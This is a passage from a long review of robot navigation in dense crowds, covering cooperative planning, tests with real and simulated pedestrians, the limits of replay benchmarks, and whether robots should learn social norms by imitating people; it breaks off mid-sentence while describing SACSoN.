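Trautman and Krause argued that predicting each person's movement more precisely would not help a robot find a way through a dense crowd. Many engineers had tried this because forecasts become less certain further into the future, and after a few seconds the places where each person might be can cover the whole floor. *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, Trautman's doctoral thesis (2013), explains that even if the robot knows exactly which path everyone will take, each additional person uses up some of the same floor, and at some density no free path remains.

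Suppose four people, each half a metre wide, walk side by side down a passage 3 metres wide. If they are evenly spaced, the remaining metre is split into five gaps of 20 centimetres. A robot 40 centimetres wide cannot fit through any of them, however accurately it predicts where the people will be. If the two people in the middle each move 15 centimetres outwards, the gap between them widens to 50 centimetres and the robot can pass.

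"Perfect" prediction in this argument means knowing the path each person would take regardless of what the robot does. Such a forecast leaves out how people respond to the robot, and in a dense crowd they make room for it by responding. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) repeats the point that perfect individual forecasts do not keep a robot from freezing unless the software also models cooperation.

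Trautman considers two ways of adding cooperation. One is to predict people's paths from the robot's path, on the assumption that everyone gives way. He rejects this because the robot would act as if it controlled the crowd, which would make it obnoxious and possibly dangerous. The other, which he and Krause chose, is to treat the robot as one more member of the crowd and predict everyone together:

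$$p(f_R,f_1,\dots,f_n)\;\propto\;\prod_{i}p(f_i)\;\prod_{i<j}\prod_{t}\left(1-\alpha\,e^{-d_{ij}(t)^2/2h^2}\right).$$

Here $f_R$ is the robot's path and $f_1$ to $f_n$ are the people's paths. Each $p(f_i)$ describes where one agent would probably go if it were alone, given its movement so far. The remaining factors make a combination of paths less likely if any two agents come close, where $d_{ij}(t)$ is the distance between agents $i$ and $j$ at time $t$. With $\alpha=0.99$, the factor is 0.01 if two agents are in the same place, 0.40 if they are $h$ apart and 0.87 if they are $2h$ apart. The robot looks for the most probable combination, takes the first step of its own path from that combination, and calculates again.

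Human-only data determine $h$, which Trautman set to the closest distance at which two pedestrians passed each other. The same factor applies to every pair, including those with the robot, so the model assumes that people make room for a robot as they do for a person. If someone keeps walking straight at the robot, though, the observations of that person gradually outweigh the expectation that they will make room, and the robot goes around.

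### Testing the planner on film of pedestrians

The first test used about eight minutes of ETH film, taken from above the doorway of a university building in Zurich. In the test scenes, a person walked through an oncoming crowd. The planner received that person's start and destination and chose its own path through the same crowd. A non-cooperative planner, which treated people's paths as fixed, did the same.

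Over ten runs, the cooperative planner's path averaged 370 pixels in the film, the pedestrian's 378 and the non-cooperative planner's 403. The cooperative planner often aimed for an opening before it appeared, while the non-cooperative one usually went around the crowd. The non-cooperative planner's path was 9% longer than the cooperative planner's on average, but the planner did not come to a standstill, so the test only mildly supports the argument about freezing.

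The larger problem is that the crowd had opened those gaps for a person, or as Trautman puts it, "the person created space". The test showed that the cooperative planner could predict how a crowd parts for a pedestrian, but the crowd might not have parted for a robot. Trautman acknowledged that a real test needed a robot among people who could react to it.

### Trials in a university cafeteria

*Robot navigation in dense human crowds* (Trautman, Ma and colleagues, 2015) reports 488 test runs in which a robot had to travel 6 metres across a busy cafeteria at the California Institute of Technology, between a buffet, a pizza counter and a soda fountain. Overhead cameras tracked the customers. To keep the calculations fast enough, the planner accounted for only the five people most likely to collide with the robot.

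In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, an earlier conference paper on the same trials, Trautman, Ma and colleagues counted a run as unsafe if an operator stopped the robot. The operator did this when the robot came within a metre of someone and neither the robot nor the person was doing anything effective to avoid a collision. The non-cooperative planner had unsafe runs more than three times as often as the best cooperative planner, which also allowed for each customer having several possible destinations.

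That comparison is too favourable to cooperation, because the planners did not face equally dense crowds. The last column of the table estimates how the cooperative planners would have done in the crowds that the non-cooperative one faced, based on the number of unsafe runs that the conference paper gives for each density.

| Planner | Runs | Unsafe runs | Share of runs in the four densest bands | Unsafe runs, adjusted for density |
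|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-cooperative | 126 | 63% | 46% | 63% |
| Cooperative, one destination per person | 89 | 28% | 27% | 42% |
| Cooperative, several possible destinations | 108 | 19% | 19% | 32% |

Cooperation still helped a good deal after the adjustment. The non-cooperative planner was unsafe about twice as often as the best cooperative one, rather than three times as often. This estimate is rough because the best cooperative planner had only five runs in the two densest bands, all of them unsafe.

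The non-cooperative planner rarely found a way through the crowd, so it tried to creep along the walls. The robot could not steer precisely enough for this, and many runs ended in an emergency stop. Assuming that people never make room therefore made the robot slower and less safe. A simpler planner, which only drove straight ahead and adjusted its speed, was always safe, but above 0.55 people per square metre it froze, stopping to wait for the crowd to thin out.

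The trials are encouraging for designers who rely on human-only data. The team had learned how individuals move from recordings of customers, and had based the safety margin $h$ on how closely pedestrians pass each other. The resulting planner worked with real people around a real robot. However, the trials measured whether the robot got through, not who made room for whom. The robot's top speed was about 0.3 metres per second, so customers may have walked around it as they would around a slow trolley.

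People also have to notice a robot before they can make way for it. The original version, with a camera on a pole and a laptop, was nearly invisible to customers once the density exceeded 0.3 people per square metre. The team added a tablet as a face, a sun hat, and more camera arms to give it the bulk of a human torso. A planner that relies on people to make way could perform much worse on a robot they don't notice.

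Trautman operated the robot himself and stayed within a few metres of it, so some customers may have been making way for him rather than the robot. He tried to behave the same way in every run, so his presence should distort the comparison between planners less than the percentages themselves. But he also decided when to stop the robot, and his judgement could have favoured the planners he had developed.

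### When one side does not make room

A simple encounter shows what happens when a robot expects cooperation and does not get it. Two agents, each a disc with a radius of 0.3 metres, approach head-on at 1 metre per second. To pass, their centres must be 0.6 metres apart sideways. ORCA splits this avoidance movement equally, so each agent shifts 0.3 metres.

Suppose one agent is a robot and the other is a person looking at a phone. The robot shifts its 0.3 metres over two seconds, while the distance between them shrinks from 6 metres to 2, but the person walks straight on. Their centres are now on lines 0.3 metres apart, so they will touch about three quarters of a second later.

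The robot can still get out of the way, but it has to move much faster. It moved sideways at 0.15 metres per second in the first two seconds. It now needs about 0.31 metres per second if it detects the problem immediately, and about 0.66 if it takes another half-second. Stopping would not be enough, because the person would walk into it.

If the robot had instead planned to shift the full 0.6 metres and the person had also shifted 0.3, they would have passed with 0.3 metres to spare. In an open hall, this mistake makes the robot's path slightly longer, but in a narrow passage or a dense crowd the extra 0.3 metres may not exist, in which case the robot freezes.

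An ORCA robot is less fragile than this example suggests because it recalculates several times a second. Each time, it makes half of the change that is still needed. If the person never reacts, the robot has made half of the total change after the first step, three quarters after the second, and seven eighths after the third. With open floor on either side, it should usually complete enough of the change in time. In a crowd, other people limit how far it can move, and the delay matters more.

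Trautman tried a predecessor of ORCA in the cafeteria and found it unsafe even with a single pedestrian. He attributes this partly to its assumption that everyone chooses velocities by the same rule and partly to noisy tracking. Simulations can remove the noise and vary only how people respond.

### Crowds that yield and crowds that do not

Santjoko, Cinun and colleagues (2026) ran such a simulation in *Learning When to Adapt*. Twenty pedestrians and a robot cross a square 12 metres wide. All the pedestrians use ORCA to avoid each other. Reactive pedestrians also avoid the robot, while non-reactive ones walk as if it were not there. A crowd can be all reactive, all non-reactive or mixed.

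The researchers used reinforcement learning to train three versions of an existing navigation program, GenSafeNav. One trained among people who yielded to it, a cautious version among people who ignored it, and a third in all the crowds used in the test. The table shows how often each program reached its goal without colliding or running out of time, and the average length of its successful paths. Each result comes from 1,250 runs.

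| Program | Everyone yields | Half the people yield | Nobody yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained where people yield | 99.2%, 10.7 m | 82.4%, 11.3 m | 59.5%, 11.6 m |
| Cautious | 100%, 16.2 m | 98.6%, 16.6 m | 97.2%, 16.5 m |
| Trained in all crowds | 99.5%, 13.9 m | 96.7%, 14.6 m | 91.9%, 15.1 m |
| ORCA | 93.1%, 15.4 m | 83.7%, 15.5 m | 66.4%, 15.0 m |
| BRNE | 86.8%, 17.8 m | 43.4%, 16.1 m | 23.0%, 16.6 m |
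| Adaptive (the researchers' own) | 99.3%, 11.0 m | 96.1%, 13.6 m | 95.5%, 15.8 m |

The version trained among people who yield performs very well among such people. When nobody yields to it, it collides in about 40% of runs, even though people still walk and avoid each other by the same rule as before. A designer who tested it only in the kind of crowd used for training would not discover this problem.

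ORCA's collision rate rises from 0.7% when everyone yields to 29% when nobody does. BRNE, a cooperative planner that Trautman helped to develop after the cafeteria trials, does worst, colliding in 76% of runs when nobody yields. The cafeteria trials showed that expecting cooperation can make a robot safer, but this depends on people cooperating.

The cautious version succeeds in at least 97% of runs in every crowd tested, but its detours make its path about 16 metres long, even where everyone would have let it through and 11 metres would have been enough. It does not freeze, which fits the argument about freezing, because the simulated crowd has only 0.14 people per square metre, about a quarter of the density at which the simplest planner in the cafeteria stopped. The cautious version might do much worse in a crowd as dense as the cafeteria's.

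### Adjusting the robot to the people around it

The adaptive program starts from the cautious one, which Santjoko and colleagues train among people who ignore the robot. They then keep what it has learned unchanged. Some of its layers represent how people affect each other, others represent how people and the robot affect each other, and a final group chooses the robot's movement.

They then train a small correction among people who yield. The correction changes the human-robot layers and the ones that choose the movement. It leaves the human-human layers alone, because people's behaviour towards each other has not changed. If $W_0$ is the table of numbers that defines a layer in the cautious program, the adapted layer uses

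$$W=W_0+\kappa\,\Delta W .$$

The correction $\Delta W$ is simple enough that the whole program needs only about 3,500 new numbers, compared with 2.5 million in the original. When $\kappa$ is 0, the robot is fully cautious, and when $\kappa$ is 1, it drives as it learned to among people who yield.

To choose $\kappa$, the robot needs an estimate of who is likely to yield. A separate program uses about two seconds of each person's movement and the robot's own state to estimate the probability $b_i$ that person $i$ is reactive. The researchers trained it on the simulator's record of who was reactive. They then let the robot drive with these estimates, added the new situations it encountered to the training data and repeated the process three times. This raised its accuracy from 77.3% to 84.8%.

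Finally, the robot averages the estimates, giving more weight to people who are close and in front of it:

$$\kappa=\frac{\sum_i w_i b_i}{\sum_i w_i},\qquad w_i=\max\!\left(0,\,1-\frac{d_i}{5}\right)\cos\frac{\psi_i}{2}.$$

Here $d_i$ is the distance to the person in metres, and $\psi_i$ is the angle between the robot's heading and the direction of the person. Suppose someone one metre straight ahead has a 10% chance of being reactive, while someone four metres away to the side has a 90% chance. Their weights are 0.80 and 0.14, which gives a $\kappa$ of 0.22, compared with 0.5 for a simple average, so the robot stays cautious until it has passed the person in front.

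### How well the adjustment works

The adaptive program's paths are nearly as short as possible when everyone yields, and it remains fairly safe when nobody does. Averaged over the five test crowds, its paths are 16.7% shorter than the cautious program's and 7.3% shorter than those of the program trained in all the crowds.

The shorter paths come with more collisions. Three of the test crowds contain both reactive and non-reactive people, as real crowds probably do. In these, the adaptive program collided in 4.9% of runs, compared with 2.8% for the program trained in all the crowds and 1.8% for the cautious one. Its paths averaged 13.6 metres, compared with 14.6 and 16.1. A delivery company would be unlikely to choose it over the cautious program, because it would have about three more collisions in every hundred trips and save only two and a half metres per trip. The company could, however,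 use a setting that makes the adaptive program more cautious, which would lengthen its paths but reduce collisions.

In the simulation, better judgement of who will yield would not help the robot much. When the researchers told it exactly which people were reactive, its average success rate rose only from 96.05% to 97.10%.

Judging real people is harder. Santjoko and colleagues tested the estimator on real paths from the PeRoI recordings of a moving robot dog. They counted people labelled as avoiding the robot as reactive and people labelled as neutral as non-reactive. They left out the 18 people labelled as attracted, who respond to the robot but do not make way for it. After training on 70% of the remaining 208 paths, the estimator had a balanced accuracy of 73.0% on the rest. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on each group, so guessing would score 50%. An older statistical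 method scored 68.8%, even though it received each person's final position as a hint.

The held-out paths included only about 18 people who avoided the robot. If each person counted equally, one more mistake among them would lower the score by nearly three percentage points, so the lead over the older method is small.

The labels are also a doubtful measure of who would yield. Someone who walks past four metres away has no reason to step aside and counts as neutral, but might gladly step aside in a narrow corridor. Finding out would require the robot to get in that person's way, so the labels cannot show whether people would yield before the robot moves into a tight gap.

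The team also tried the adaptive program on a small wheeled robot, a Jackal, with three pedestrians, one of whom ignored it. The adaptive program succeeded in all 30 trials with simulated pedestrians, compared with 23 for the program trained among yielding people. The adaptive program's path was 26.3% shorter than the cautious program's. Real people took part only in demonstrations and were told either to yield or to keep walking. In all of these tests, the researchers told the robot which pedestrians were reactive. The tests therefore show that the correction works on a real machine, but not that the whole system can handle strangers, because it would have to work out for itself which of them were reactive.

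The simulation also treats people's reactivity as independent of what the robot does. In one test crowd, each person has a 5% chance of switching at random every quarter of a second. In the gymnasium experiments, walkers gave up their lead less often when the robot made room for them, so the robot's motion probably affected who yielded. A robot that becomes more cautious around unyielding people could also encourage people to yield less, and this simulator could not show that effect.

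### Why recorded people cannot settle the question

Many designers test their robots against recorded people instead of simulated ones. For example, Biswas, Wang and colleagues (2022) developed SocNavBench as a standard test for robots among pedestrians. It has 33 scenes from ETH and UCY, with an average of 44 pedestrians in each. A simulated robot has to cross the scene while the pedestrians repeat their recorded movements. If it collides with someone, that person keeps walking as recorded.

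A robot steered by the social force model crossed 32 of the 33 scenes without hitting anyone, though it took long, looping paths. ORCA crossed 24 without a collision, and SA-CADRL, which was trained with reinforcement learning, crossed 18. A planner that ignored pedestrians crossed 9.

These scores favour software that does not rely on people to make way. Biswas and colleagues knew that the recorded pedestrians would not do their half of the avoiding, so they changed ORCA's settings to make the robot do all of it. In the head-on encounter above, the robot would plan to shift the full 0.6 metres. The change is sensible for the test, but the score no longer describes a robot that relies on people to do their share.

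The same problem makes SA-CADRL's result hard to interpret. It hit pedestrians in 14 scenes, but its developers had trained and tested it among agents that all followed the same policy and so avoided it too. It may be dangerous, or real pedestrians might have stepped aside in most of those scenes. When Day and Karamouzas ran CADRL, a closely related program, on a real robot, the robot had near misses but no collisions, although it was slow and met only six students.

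A replay test can therefore show that a robot depends on people to yield, but not whether they would. It also shows little about how much a robot loses by being cautious. Someone walking down the middle of an aisle 1.5 metres wide leaves about 45 centimetres on either side. A robot 60 centimetres wide doesn't fit, so in a replay it has to turn back or be hit. A real person would probably move 15 centimetres to one side. Biswas and colleagues say their test works badly in supermarket aisles and hospital hallways, because making someone move over can be perfectly polite there.

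Another kind of replay test, which puts the robot in the place of one of the recorded pedestrians, can hide the opposite mistake. The other people made room for that pedestrian and repeat the same movements in the replay, so they seem to cooperate with a robot that follows a similar path. A robot that relied far too much on cooperation could therefore pass the test and then collide with real people who did not make room. Trautman's first test had this weakness.

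Biswas and colleagues defend replaying recorded paths by arguing that a polite robot should not make people leave the paths they prefer. This standard is reasonable for a laundry robot in a hospital, where nurses and patients should take precedence. In a crowd, however, people were already making room for each other when they were filmed, so their recorded paths are not quite the ones they would have preferred. Requiring a robot to disturb nobody therefore holds it to a stricter standard than the people who were filmed.

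Their other defence is that simulated people who react also have flaws. Any formula for how people respond includes assumptions about speed, distance and politeness, and a robot may do well only because it suits the formula. The simulations by Santjoko and colleagues have this problem because every pedestrian follows ORCA. Biswas and colleagues conclude that tests with real people are still necessary.

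Still, interactive tests can expose mistakes that replay misses. Patel and Chernova (2026), in *Robots That Take Initiative*, found this with household robots that try to help without being asked. Earlier methods did well against a fixed model of the user. When the simulated user adapted to what the robot had done, the same methods did far worse, and some created more work than they saved. The adapting user was a language model rather than a person, and tidying a home is very different from crossing a station hall. But in both cases the robot changes what people do next, and a fixed record does not include that change.

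A designer who only has data on people without robots can at least test the planner in simulated crowds where everyone yields, where half do and where nobody does. If the results are similar, the planner does not depend much on whether people yield. If they differ as much as they did for the program trained among yielding people, the designer needs to watch real people around the robot before relying on the planner.

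## Robots that learn social norms by copying people

A robot that can predict where people will walk still has to decide how to behave among them, such as whether to wait behind a slow family, squeeze past or ask them to let it through. Rules for such choices are hard to write as formulas, so many researchers let the robot learn them from recordings of people. But a robot can learn the wrong behavior from these recordings even if all its predictions are right.

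### Learning what walkers care about

The most direct way to copy people is behaviour cloning, a form of imitation learning in which a program learns to make the movement that a demonstrator made in the same situation. Inverse reinforcement learning estimates the preferences behind people's movements, expressed as rewards and penalties that would explain their behaviour, rather than using rewards chosen by a designer as ordinary reinforcement learning does. A robot can then apply the same rewards and penalties in places where nobody was filmed.

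Kretzschmar, Spies and colleagues (2016), in *Socially Compliant Mobile Robot Navigation via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied this to pedestrians. They describe the joint path $x$ of everyone in an encounter by a list of measurements $f(x)$, such as how long people take, how sharply they accelerate and how close they come to obstacles. The model assumes that

$$p_\theta(x)=\frac{1}{Z(\theta)}\,e^{-\theta^{\top}f(x)},$$

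where the weights $\theta$ express how much people avoid each thing and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Training compares the average measurements in the model's paths with those in the recordings. If the model's walkers accelerate more sharply than the real ones, the weight on acceleration goes up. This continues until the averages match.

The model handles the choice of side similarly. Suppose it assigns passing on the left a cost 1 higher than passing on the right. It then predicts that people will pass on the right $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or 73%, of the time. If the recorded people passed on the right 90% of the time, training raises the difference in cost to about 2.2.

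One set of recordings came from a room of about 11 by 8 metres, where four people memorised newspaper articles at numbered spots and all walked to the next spot at a signal. The reading kept their minds off how they were walking. The other set was 12 minutes of the ETH data, filmed at a hotel entrance. Ten people then watched animated paths and judged whether each came from a person or a program. They judged 68% of the method's paths to be human, compared with 35% for the social force model and 79% for real human paths. The method evidently copies pedestrians well, but the judges were watching animations rather than facing an approaching machine.

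The team also tried the method on a robotic wheelchair, which plans its own path jointly with everyone else's, as Trautman and Krause's cooperative planner does. When two people walking side by side blocked a hallway, the wheelchair's planner predicted that they would make room, and they did. These runs were demonstrations, so to compare the method with a conventional planner, the team used a simulation. The simulation replayed the movements of two people who had stepped aside for a third person in a hallway, so the comparison had the same weakness as Trautman's first test.

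Kretzschmar and colleagues acknowledge that copying people is not desirable in every application, and their method can also learn from someone steering the robot. Other researchers still use pedestrians as the example to copy. In *Learning How Pedestrians Navigate*, Fahad, Chen and Guo use a large open dataset of pedestrian paths as their "expert demonstrations" and represent the rewards with a neural network.

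### Sensors worn by walkers

Overhead footage shows where people went but not what they could see. Nguyen, Nazeri and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Human-Like Social Robot Navigation*, therefore put a robot's sensors on people as they walked. Their dataset, MuSoHu, covers about 100 kilometres and 20 hours of walking by 13 people on a university campus and around Washington, DC. Each person wore a helmet with a laser scanner, cameras and microphones, and carried a laptop. They often walked a route three times, once casually, once normally and once in a rush.

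MuSoHu was recorded with sensors on a helmet worn by a walking person, so software has to calculate the walker's speed and turning from the helmet's motion. When an operator drives a robot with a joystick, the commands can be recorded exactly. The helmet's sensors also bob with every step and sit higher than they would on most robots. A program that learns from MuSoHu therefore has to apply what it learned to a robot that moves differently and usually has a lower viewpoint.

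As a first test, Nguyen and colleagues used behaviour cloning on ten of the roughly 300 walks to train a program that turns laser readings into a speed and a turning rate. A wheeled robot and a four-legged robot both avoided obstacles when running the program. This is a useful proof of concept, but a robot can avoid obstacles without following social norms, and the program used none of the video or sound, where a glance or an apology might appear.

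### Training on walking videos

Videos that people post of their walks through cities are far more plentiful than recordings from special helmets, and two systems from December 2025 learn from such videos. In *UrbanNav*, Mei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a program on a very large collection of walking videos, then adjusted it with a small amount of real-world data. *Stereo4DWalker* (2025) uses stereo videos from the internet.

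*Learning Social Navigation from Internet Videos in the Policy State Space* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, September 2026) describes a system that allows a direct comparison between copying the walker and learning in another way. The researchers collected 44 walking-tour videos from 29 cities. Software estimated which ground was walkable and where each pedestrian went. A simulated robot could move freely through the scene while the filmed people repeated their recorded paths.

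One version of the program imitated the person holding the camera and reached its goal without a collision in 55.3% of test scenes. Another version learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for progress and a penalty for collisions, and succeeded in 91.4%. Training the imitating version further with reinforcement learning gave 90.0%, so the imitation did not help. An imitator is trained only on situations that a competent walker got into, so after a small mistake it may face a situation with no example to follow. The version that used only reinforcement learning was also trained on recovering from mistakes.

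The walkers' own paths were also unsuitable for the robot. When the simulated robot followed them exactly, it collided in 28% of scenes, mostly with pedestrians. The robot is a rectangle of 70 by 50 centimetres and cannot twist to fit through a gap as a person can. Some of the collisions may also come from errors in estimating positions from video, since the real walkers presumably didn't collide with someone every minute or so.

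The more successful program therefore learned from the filmed crowd without copying the walker's manners, and its rewards did not cover politeness. The team also tried adding a penalty for coming within 1.2 metres of anyone, a common way to make robots respect personal space. Success fell to 85.0%, collisions with pedestrians rose from 4.4% to 11.5%, and the robot spent more time close to people. Such a penalty can evidently make a robot worse at getting through a crowd, though a differently designed one might have worked better.

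Wang and colleagues then put the program on a four-legged robot, which had to travel 8 to 10 metres through scripted encounters with real people, indoors and outdoors. A trial was a success if the robot reached the goal without hitting anything or coming within 0.3 metres of a pedestrian. The program succeeded in 19 of 20 trials. It failed once, because the robot's speed limit of half a metre per second left it too little time to get out of someone's way. A conventional planner succeeded in 8 trials, and a version of the program trained among simulated people who reacted to it succeeded in 15. With 20 trials each, the difference between 15 and 19 could be chance.

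The good result fits the simulations by Santjoko and colleagues, because this robot also trained among people who never made room for it. The trials measured whether the robot arrived safely but did not record pedestrians' opinions of it.

### The argument for copying

Researchers who train robots on pedestrians rarely set out the whole argument, but it seems to need four claims:

1. People who walk among others follow shared norms.
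2. Recordings of these people show what the norms are.
3. The same norms are right for a machine.
4. People will accept a machine that follows them.

There is good evidence that people follow norms. Albeaik and colleagues found that more than nine in ten passers-by respected the space of a walking group. Norms also develop at work. In *But Where Are You Going?!*, Fraune and Knepper report five studies at Amazon's warehouses, where people and robots move carts through the same aisles. In one, a researcher worked a shift moving carts, with no robots present. The aisles were mostly 1.2 to 1.8 metres wide and a cart took up nearly the whole width, so people had to cooperate to pass. Whoever could move more easily gave way. People with empty hands stepped aside for people with loads, and people with loaded pallet jacks made way for people with carts, which are harder to steer.

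Some common behavior breaks the rules, however. The warehouse trains its workers to signal by voice and hand at intersections, but the researcher rarely saw them do so. Instead, the workers guessed where others were going from context. For instance, they knew that full pallet jacks usually head for the loading doors. A robot that copied the workers would learn not to signal. Yet when the same company asked workers what they wanted from robots, they asked for signals such as blinkers, and some wanted a sound at blind corners.

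MuSoHu shows how hard it can be to tell good conduct from bad in a recording. Its labels include 50 cases of walking across a line of waiting people and only five of waiting in line. They also include more cases of walking against the traffic than with it. Neither behaviour is necessarily rude, since a person may have to cross a queue to reach a door, and people walk in both directions on a two-way pavement. But a program that learns only from movements cannot distinguish a walker who excused herself from one who pushed through.

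### What the recordings leave out

Much of how people settle who goes where does not show in their paths. In the warehouse, workers chose a passing side partly by looking at each other, from about 3 metres away in cluttered aisles and as much as 15 metres in open ones. They also planned ahead to avoid passing each other, sometimes by making a U-turn. A camera in the aisle would miss this courtesy because the workers never meet there.

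Daulatabad and Nath (2024), in *Learning Strategies for Successful Crowd Navigation*, similarly object that surveillance film is too coarse to capture eye contact, a gesture or a tap on the shoulder. They add that even film that captured these would not be enough, because people may respond very differently to a tap from a robot than to one from a person, and a robot may have no sensor to feel a person's tap. They collected their own training data by steering a robot through a university hallway with a joystick, so the people they recorded were reacting to a robot.

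Differences in local custom are another difficulty. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a robot should behave differently in cultures where people are comfortable walking very close together than in cultures where they prefer more distance. The setting matters even within one country. In an online survey of people in the United States and Canada, most preferred to pass another person on the right, but the researcher in Amazon's warehouse saw very little preference for either side because people steered their loads to wherever there was room.

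Training on many places does not solve this, because it can blur their customs together. The program trained on walking tours receives positions, a map and its goal, but not the name of the city, so it would have to infer the local custom from the people around it.

People also treat each other unequally. Joosse, Lohse and colleagues (2021) note in *Making Appearances* that the distance people keep from each other depends on gender, age and cultural background, among other things. A robot that learned from video could pick up these differences and keep further from some groups than others. Many people would find this offensive in a company's robot in a station hall. A program that receives only people's positions cannot treat groups differently in this way, but it also cannot give extra room to someone on crutches. The warehouse workers did want priority for people with heavy loads, a restricted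 view or limited mobility. A recording contains both kinds of unequal treatment, so a designer has to decide which to keep.

### Norms that depend on being human

Some human norms would make little sense for a machine, even if a recording showed them perfectly. Fraune and Knepper cite the idea of a "pedestrian bargain", in which everyone behaves competently and trusts others to do the same. This trust depends partly on what people have in common. Two walkers can each look where they are going, get hurt, and complain if the other behaves badly. A robot may be heavier than the person in front of it, cannot be embarrassed, and risks only repair costs in a collision.

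Gaze is perhaps the easiest of these to replace. Workers in the Amazon studies suggested that the robot use lights, sounds or a brief stop to show it had detected them. Some thought it should turn its body as if to look both ways before entering an intersection. Nguyen and colleagues propose that studying how people communicate could help designers decide whether a robot needs a head, turn signals or a voice. In these cases, designers can learn from human behaviour what information people need and have the machine convey it by other means.

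The difference in vulnerability affects how a machine should avoid people. *What are Social Norms for Low-speed Autonomous Vehicle Navigation in Crowded Environments?* (Golchoubian, Ghafurian and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 116 people about a self-driving golf cart in a shopping mall or an airport. When a pedestrian crossed the cart's path, respondents thought it safer for the cart to slow down or stop than to steer around the person. For a child running about, they thought a complete stop safer and more intelligent than a detour. Olivier and colleagues found that two walkers often avoid each other by turning, so a cart that copied pedestrians would more often steer around people, which respondents thought less safe.

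Respondents also applied traffic norms to the cart. Where everyone in a corridor was walking the same way, those who imagined themselves as pedestrians wanted the cart on the left, mainly because faster vehicles overtake on that side in their countries. They did not expect the cart to ask a group to let it through, and respondents rated asking as less safe than following the group. People may hear such a request as more of a demand when it comes from a vehicle behind them, even though asking is polite between people.

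The survey used sketches seen from above, so respondents did not experience a real cart approaching. Their answers also depended on whether they imagined being a passenger or a pedestrian. When the cart was stuck behind one person, passengers thought it should wait, while pedestrians said they would move aside, often because they disliked having it behind them. A designer who measured only how readily people step aside might miss this discomfort and assume they moved willingly.

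In *Be a Robot! Robot Navigation Patterns in a Path Crossing Scenario*, Lichtenthäler, Peters and colleagues asked people to show how a robot should move by steering one. Forty-six participants drove the robot between a storeroom and a shelf in a mock grocery store while an experimenter playing a customer walked across its path. In 76.7% of 1,218 crossings, participants drove straight and stopped, or moved in short bursts, when the customer came close. They curved around the customer in only 3.7%.

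This agrees with the survey, but the controls made stopping the obvious choice. The robot could only stop or drive at 0.7 metres per second, so participants could not slow it down gently, as a pedestrian would. The customer was also told to keep going even if the robot was about to hit her. Participants saw the encounter from the robot's side, and people who steer a robot politely might want it to behave differently when they are the ones walking past.

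### What workers want from robots

Amazon's workers are better placed to judge, since some had shared their aisles with robots for months or years. In a focus group and three studies, they wanted predictable robots above all. They asked for robots that drive in straight lines, keep a constant distance from the walls, rarely jerk and never reverse suddenly. In one study, workers did not want the robot to change its behavior when they were in a hurry.

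That last request is the opposite of what people often do for each other, which is to let someone in a rush go first. It makes sense for a machine whose understanding people don't fully trust, because a worker can plan around a simple robot but has to guess what a clever one will do. Fraune and Knepper found that most participants in one study at first assumed the robots would be unable to take them into account, and were content to adjust to the robots. They asked for the right of way, and for robots to leave tight passages before people arrived, only after the researchers suggested that robots might become smarter.

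Some of the workers' wishes are hard to meet. The focus group wanted robots to stay 3 to 4.5 metres away, which is impossible when a robot has to pass them in an aisle less than 2 metres wide. They also wanted robots to behave consistently but give special consideration to people with heavy loads. The studies were small, one researcher sorted all the comments into themes, and nobody had yet tested the suggestions on the robots. Warehouse workers also share training and a familiar layout, so visitors to a station hall may need quite different things. Still, the workers' first priority was a robot that is easy to understand, and closely imitating a person does not necessarily make a robot easier to understand.

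### When a robot breaks the rules

People may not hold a robot to human norms. Joosse and colleagues tested this with 85 participants. While each participant looked for figures on a "Where's Waldo" poster, either a person or a robot 1.4 metres tall came up very close to them, at 0.4 or 1 metre per second. Observers scored the participants' reactions from video, with possible totals from 3 to 15. The average total was 11.26 for the person and 9.71 for the robot. Participants were about equally likely to step away from the person and the robot, and speed made no significant difference.

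Joosse and colleagues conclude that people are more lenient towards a robot, perhaps because they do not expect it to know better. This would weaken the case for copying people, since a robot that breaks some human norms might cause little offence. But the total reaction is an odd measure of offence, because it includes pleasant expressions and leaning towards the visitor as well as anxiety and surprise. The negative reactions on their own were also weaker towards the robot, which supports the conclusion better than the total does.

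The comparison has other problems. Participants could hear the robot's motors as it approached, while the person wore flat shoes and arrived quietly. The robot was also shorter than the person. The person had been told to avoid eye contact and show no expression, which is unusual behaviour for someone standing so close. The researchers calculated that they needed 136 participants, and they had earlier drawn a different conclusion from the same experiment. The finding is plausible and fits the forgiving comments about the car in *Ghost Driver*, but it is not firmly established.

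To follow up on the noise, the researchers ran a second experiment with motor sounds designed to communicate what the robot was about to do. The sounds improved people's impression of its approach. A robot that learned only from pedestrians would never discover this, because pedestrians don't make sounds to signal that they are slowing down.

People's leniency toward robots probably has limits. They can forgive a slow robot for standing too close, but a heavy cart that does the same may frighten them. Where people do excuse such behavior, designers can worry less about small mistakes, but that hardly justifies designing robots to make them.

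### Human driving habits in a robotaxi

The same question arises for cars, with higher stakes. In *Toward developing socially compliant automated vehicles*, Dong, van Arem and Farah (2025) define a well-behaved automated vehicle as one that follows formal and informal traffic rules as well as local driving cultures. This definition gives no simple answer when drivers customarily break a formal rule. They also point out that researchers have done little to model how driving norms differ between cultures.

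Waymo's robotaxis may be an example. In 2025 the company made them drive more assertively to fit in better with human traffic. That autumn, the school district in Austin, Texas, reported about twenty cases in which Waymo's cars had illegally passed stopped school buses. Waymo changed its software, but the district then reported more cases, and the company issued a recall in December.

Human drivers also pass stopped school buses, but Waymo acknowledged only a problem in its software, not that its cars had learned the habit from people. The cars might have learned from human driving that it is normal to move on, but they might also have misread the bus's signals or followed a badly written rule about when a stopped car may continue. The more assertive driving came in the same year, so the two may be connected, but the timing doesn't prove it. To show that imitation was the cause, engineers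 would have to trace the decision through the software, or compare versions trained with and without the relevant human driving.

Designers should make stopping for a school bus a fixed requirement rather than let a car learn whether to stop from examples of human driving, because the law is clear and the children are vulnerable. The car can still use those examples to learn things like how quickly to pull away at a junction.

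### Disturbing people as little as possible

A robot can be considerate without imitating people. In *SACSoN*, Hirose and colleagues train a robot to affect the behavior of people around it as little as possible. They start by asking whether a person would have walked the same way if the robot had not intruded.

The training relies on their program for predicting people's paths around the robot, which makes two predictions for each of the robot's plans. In one, the robot stops where it is and gives way. In the other, it carries out the plan. The penalty is the average squared distance between the two predicted paths,

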